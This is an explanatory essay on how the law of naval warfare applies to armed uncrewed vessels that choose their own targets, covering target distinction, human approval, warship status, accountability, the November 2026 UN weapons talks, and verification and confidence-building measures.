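The law of war already forbids one part of unrestricted engagement, firing at everything unfamiliar. A navy may attack a ship only if it has good reason to think the ship is a military target, so a vessel that fired this way would break the law nearly every time it met neutral traffic. No treaty bans the other part, firing without human approval. In November 2026 a majority of the governments at a UN conference wanted to start negotiating a treaty on weapons that can do this, but Russia and the United States prevented it.

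### Which ships may a navy attack?

The basic duty is called distinction. Armed forces must tell military targets apart from civilians and civilian property, and attack only the military targets. The San Remo Manual, the guide that also lists the conditions for a lawful blockade, applies this to ships. The Newport Manual, which the US Naval War College published in 2023 as a restatement of the law as it stands, also limits attacks to military targets. The San Remo rules work roughly like this:

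| Ship | When a navy may attack it |
|---|---|
| Enemy warship | At any time, unless it has surrendered |
| Enemy merchant ship | If it helps the enemy's forces, for example by carrying troops or passing on intelligence; if it sails in convoy with enemy warships; if it is armed well enough to damage a warship; or if it resists an order to stop |
| Neutral merchant ship | If it helps the enemy's forces or sails in convoy with enemy warships; or if the navy reasonably suspects it of carrying military cargo or breaking a blockade, and it clearly refuses to stop after a warning |
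| Hospital ship, civilian passenger ship, small coastal fishing boat | Only if it abuses its protection, and then only under strict conditions |

A vessel under unrestricted engagement would check none of this. Under the manual, navies unsure whether a protected ship is helping the enemy are to presume that it isn't, but this vessel would treat every unknown ship as a target. It would also fire on a warship that had surrendered.

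Declaring an exclusion zone would not make such attacks lawful, because under the San Remo Manual the same rules apply inside and outside a zone. Even in a remote area that seemed to hold only enemy warships, the navy would have to keep checking which ships were there, and a vessel designed to fire without identifying its targets is badly suited to that.

The table also shows that a neutral tanker becomes a lawful target for one side if it accepts an escort from the other side's warships. An escort from a neutral navy does not have this effect, so a country under blockade has a good legal reason to ask neutral governments to escort tankers.

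Governments disagree about what counts as "helping the enemy". The US Navy's legal handbook allows attacks on economic targets that sustain an enemy's ability to fight, which could include exports that pay for the war. Many other countries reject this. Under the American view, a tanker could be a target just for carrying enemy oil, and no camera or radar can identify that cargo.

### Does the law require human approval?

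No rule expressly requires a person to authorise each attack. However, the San Remo Manual requires "those who plan, decide upon or execute an attack" to gather what information they can about civilian ships in the area, and to call off an attack once it is clear that the harm to civilians would be excessive.

Some lawyers conclude that a person has to make these judgements every time, because software cannot owe a legal duty. Others reply that the commander who sends out a weapon is the person who plans the attack, and can meet the duty by choosing the time and place carefully. This view fits the homing torpedoes that navies have used for decades with little legal objection. Like advance permission to attack, it becomes harder to defend the longer the patrol lasts.

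### Is an uncrewed vessel a warship?

Normally only warships and military aircraft may attack or stop ships at sea. The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea defines a warship as a ship of a state's armed forces that carries outward marks of its nationality, has a commissioned officer in command, and has a crew under military discipline. An uncrewed vessel can carry the marks, and its commander can sit ashore, but the crew requirement is harder to meet.

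The remote operators could count as the crew, which is plausible when somebody is steering the vessel but much less so when it has been out of contact for two weeks. Alternatively, the vessel could count as a weapon, like a torpedo, which needs no crew. This fits the explosive boats that Marchant compares to ammunition, but a 58-metre vessel with missile launchers is hard to describe as a munition.

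Governments have a reason to prefer warship status in peacetime, because other countries are not allowed to board or seize a warship. In December 2016 a Chinese navy ship picked up a small American underwater drone off the Philippines. The United States protested that the drone had the same kind of immunity, and China returned it within a week.

In September 2026, Britain's Ministry of Defence was still working on how to classify and regulate its own uncrewed surface vessels, according to Allison (2026) in *Rules for Navy uncrewed surface vessels make progress*.

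An article from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, asks whether a ship with nobody aboard can claim self-defence, and whether its owner can claim it after losing only a machine. It predicts that the two sides in a South China Sea conflict would answer differently. The side with uncrewed vessels would call them warships, while a neighbour without any might call them illegal and retaliate. The article compares this to the dispute over submarines a century ago, which ended because too many navies wanted them. Ukraine's uncrewed boats may already have partly settled the matter, since the lack of a crew has done little to limit their use.

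### Who is responsible for a wrongful attack?

A state is responsible for what its armed forces do in war, including sending out a vessel that chooses its own targets. It may owe compensation even if the vessel hits a ship that nobody meant to attack. Stop Killer Robots (2026), a coalition that campaigns for a treaty on such weapons, welcomed a line in a March draft from the UN talks confirming that responsibility cannot pass to a machine.

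Convicting a person is harder, because war crimes generally require intent or knowledge, though recklessness is sometimes enough. If software mistakes a ferry for a frigate, the programmer, the tester and the commander may each have acted reasonably. Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch diplomat who chaired the UN expert talks, told Reuters that some governments want new rules to close supposed gaps like this, according to ThePrint.

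Unrestricted engagement leaves much less of a gap in responsibility. If the vessel sinks a neutral ferry, it is operating as ordered, and whoever gave those orders in a busy strait knew what would happen. Responsibility is harder to assign when a vessel is supposed to identify its targets and fails. A commander who kept sending out vessels after learning of a fault would be easier to blame than one who encountered it for the first time.

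### What states agreed in November 2026

States discuss autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which has 128 members. Its five protocols deal with particular weapons, such as blinding lasers. Members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement.

A group of government experts held 30 days of formal meetings on autonomous weapons over three years, and agreed a report on 4 September. The following week, In den Bosch summarised it at a meeting recorded in the United Nations' automatic transcript, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*. The report describes what an autonomous weapon is, calls for control and human judgment to ensure that attacks comply with the law, and covers testing, risk and accountability.

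The description could matter a great deal for ships. In den Bosch explained in another United Nations transcript that it depends on what a system can do, whatever its designers intended. An armed vessel that can choose its own targets would therefore seem to count as autonomous even while its orders required human approval to fire. A weapon aimed at a particular formation that people have picked out differs from one that chooses its own targets within a class, which is close to the American distinction between "those four frigates" and "any frigate of that type".

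The report is not binding, and several governments were disappointed with it. Austria complained that a few delegations had forced large last-minute changes and that important paragraphs had disappeared. Human Rights Watch nevertheless considered it a good enough basis for negotiating a treaty (*UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing*, 2026).

The CCW's members met in Geneva from 16 to 21 November to decide what to do next. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiations on a binding protocol. Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding agreement or were open to one, as Jurist reports. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the proposal shrank during the week:

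1. It began as a plan to negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028.
2. By Friday afternoon it was a "framework protocol", mostly to spell out existing law.
3. That night it became an instrument with binding and non-binding parts.
4. At about two on Saturday morning the text still included the words "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both.
5. By half past three, both had gone. States agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument".

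Løvold's newsletter comes from Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, but the Associated Press gives much the same account of the outcome in *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), published by ABC News. The experts now have 2027 and 2028 to write the text, and states will not decide whether it is binding until the experts finish. A binding protocol is still possible, but Russia or the United States could spend two years shaping the text and then refuse to be bound by it.

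### The objectors' case

At the September meeting, Russia repeated its view that existing law is enough and argued that autonomous weapons could reduce harm in war. The United States praised the experts' report but wanted more time to work out how existing rules apply and when a modified weapon needs a new legal review. It suggested that countries voluntarily share how they handle these questions. In November it favoured voluntary norms over a treaty.

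Some less prominent objectors had more specific worries. Turkey said the report should not require constant human control in every phase of a weapon's use, or oblige anyone to hand over source code or training data. India pointed out that countries face different threats, and did not want rules that would stigmatise the technology or hold back research.

Existing law already prohibits unrestricted engagement, so the claim that existing law is enough is strongest there. The claim is much weaker on human approval, where the law is vague and governments disagree about what it means. The majority argued that the laws of war were not written with automated targeting in mind. Russia's claim about reducing harm could prove right if software identifies targets better than a frightened crew does, but nobody has shown that such software works in a crowded strait.

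Campaigners also worry that rules will be harder to agree once every navy owns the weapons. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the November decision a "significant achievement" but admitted that it fell short of the binding deal the secretary-general had wanted.

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) made the most useful proposal for naval war. It wanted to forbid autonomous weapons from targeting people directly and to let them attack only things that are military "by nature". A frigate is military by nature, but a tanker becomes a target only because of what it does, such as carrying fuel for a fleet. Under this rule, software could attack a warship it had identified, but a person would have to decide whether to attack any merchant ship. The drafters would need to say whether attacking a frigate with 200 people aboard counts as targeting people.

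### An incidents-at-sea agreement for uncrewed vessels

Two rivals could also make a smaller agreement without waiting for the talks in Geneva. The best model is the Incidents at Sea Agreement, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in May 1972 after years of collisions and near misses. Their ships were to keep clear of each other, stop simulating attacks by aiming guns and missile launchers at each other, and warn mariners a few days before dangerous exercises. The two navies also met every year to review complaints.

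The agreement did not limit what either navy could own. It needed no inspectors, because a captain could see whether a Soviet ship was pointing a gun. CNAS credits the agreement with making collisions fewer and less severe, but the Soviet shouldering of the 1980s shows that it did not end them.

CNAS proposes extending existing agreements of this kind to uncrewed vessels in three steps. First, the United States and friendly navies in the Pacific would announce rules for their own vessels. Washington would then propose a few modest measures to China, and later a fuller set, including radio frequencies on which crewed ships could contact uncrewed ones and a promise not to blind each other's navigation sensors. Either side could suspend most of the rules at any time.

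CNAS accepts that agreements of this kind rarely succeed. China and India had agreed to limit forces on their border, but their troops still killed each other there in 2020. The agreements may have kept the death toll down, since the soldiers fought with fists and clubs instead of guns. China also tends to want trust before it accepts verification, while Western governments usually hope verification will create trust.

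Several measures look promising until one asks how a rival would check them:

| Measure | What a rival could check | What it could not check |
|---|---|---|
| Keep uncrewed vessels a set distance from crewed warships | Distance, speed and direction, by radar | What the vessel will do if someone else comes too close |
| Mark uncrewed vessels and announce where they patrol | Lights, markings and broadcasts | Vessels that nobody announced, and whether a person approves shots |
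| Signal when the owner loses control | Whether the signal is on | Whether the owner has really lost control |
| Keep armed autonomous vessels out of busy straits | Whether an uncrewed surface vessel is there | Whether it is autonomous, and what is underwater |
| Put no nuclear weapons on uncrewed vessels | Very little | Most of it |

CNAS recommends the nuclear promise but also lists nuclear weapons among the things that are hard to verify. The promise might still be worth having, because a government that broke it would have to hide the breach from its allies and from any engineer who might reveal it.

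An enforceable ban on autonomous vessels in straits would have to cover every armed uncrewed surface vessel, including those with a human operator, because nobody can tell from the outside whether a person must approve a shot. Navies that keep human approval would then give up useful boats. The ban would also need the agreement of the navies it restricts, because all ships have a right to pass through most international straits in peacetime.

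Such a ban could work fairly well for surface vessels. If a rival has a 20% chance of noticing each forbidden passage, it has an 89% chance of noticing at least one of ten. If it has only a 2% chance of noticing each passage by an underwater vehicle, that chance falls to 18%.

Few navies would keep a vessel marked with a light in wartime, because it would help the enemy aim. Like the 1972 agreement, most of these measures are therefore ways to prevent a war and would do little to restrain one once it began.

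### Can anyone check the firing rule?

A rival would learn more about whether a vessel identifies its targets from its attacks than from its hull. In the earlier example of a strait with 500 ships, about 98% of attacks under unrestricted engagement hit the wrong ship, compared with about 34% when the vessels attacked only recognised enemies. A fleet's first five victims would be about 200 times as likely to all be neutral or friendly under unrestricted engagement as under the narrower rule. A fault shared by every vessel could produce the same pattern, but the owner would then have good reason to admit the fault and recall the vessels.

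Investigators could not tell from a wreck whether a person had approved the attack. If software misidentifies a ferry as a warship, an officer who relies on it will sink the ferry just as the software would on its own. An attack during heavy jamming would raise suspicion that nobody had approved it, because jamming can cut a ship off from its operators, but a commander might have approved it beforehand.

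A navy could log who approved each attack, when, and what they saw. At the end of each day it could compute a short digital fingerprint of each record and give only the fingerprints to a neutral country. After a disputed sinking, the navy would release the record of that attack without revealing the others, and anyone could use the fingerprint to confirm that nobody had edited the record since. The navy would not have to disclose the source code that Turkey wants to protect.

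A fingerprint cannot prove that the record was accurate when the navy made it. A government could program its vessels to log approvals that nobody gave, although it would have to plan this in advance and many people might know about it. Explosive boats destroy their own records, so the operators' station would have to keep a copy. In practice, logs would mostly help an honest navy defend itself against false accusations.

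States could agree to pay compensation for any neutral ship their uncrewed vessels hit, whether a person or software made the decision to fire. At $100 million a ship, compensation for the 470 neutral ships in the example would come to $47 billion, which would give even a fairly ruthless government a reason to identify its targets. Navies would not have to reveal how their software works.

Compensation is hard to collect, so a government that expects to win a war may not worry much about having to pay it. In 1996, nearly eight years after the *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655, the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the victims' families, without admitting legal liability. Iraq eventually paid more than $52 billion for its 1990 invasion of Kuwait, but only because it had lost a war and the UN Security Council took a share of its oil revenue.

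### Does a rule bind a state that has already refused?

A new treaty on human approval would bind only the states that joined it. The duty of distinction, however, binds every state because it is part of customary law, and in 1996 the International Court of Justice counted it among the basic principles that no state may violate. A government that stayed out of the treaty could therefore legally refuse to require human approval, but it would still have to distinguish a tanker from a frigate. If it violated that duty, its enemy would still owe the same duty to neutral ships.

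A treaty could still affect other countries even if the main offender did not join. Its members could refuse to sell engines, sensors or satellite links for banned vessels, and close their ports to those vessels. Allies that joined would know what to expect from each other's ships. In the repeated game, restraint lasted longer when players could detect cheating quickly, and a treaty that required members to keep logs would help them detect it among themselves.

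Løvold thinks supporters of binding rules must now look outside the CCW. Governments frustrated by the CCW did this in 1997, when they negotiated their own treaty banning anti-personnel landmines. More than 160 countries joined, though Russia, China and the United States did not. In September, South Korea, India and South Africa warned against splitting the talks on autonomous weapons between several forums, partly because the leading military powers might ignore a new one.

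The landmine treaty reduced the use of mines for many years, but in 2025 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states announced that they were leaving because they feared Russia, which had never joined. A treaty requiring human approval of every attack could lose members in the same way once they faced a navy that had dropped that requirement. Members might find it easier to keep a narrower rule in wartime, such as the ICRC's, which would let their vessels attack identified warships without approval when communications were jammed, but would still require a person to decide on attacks against merchant ships.
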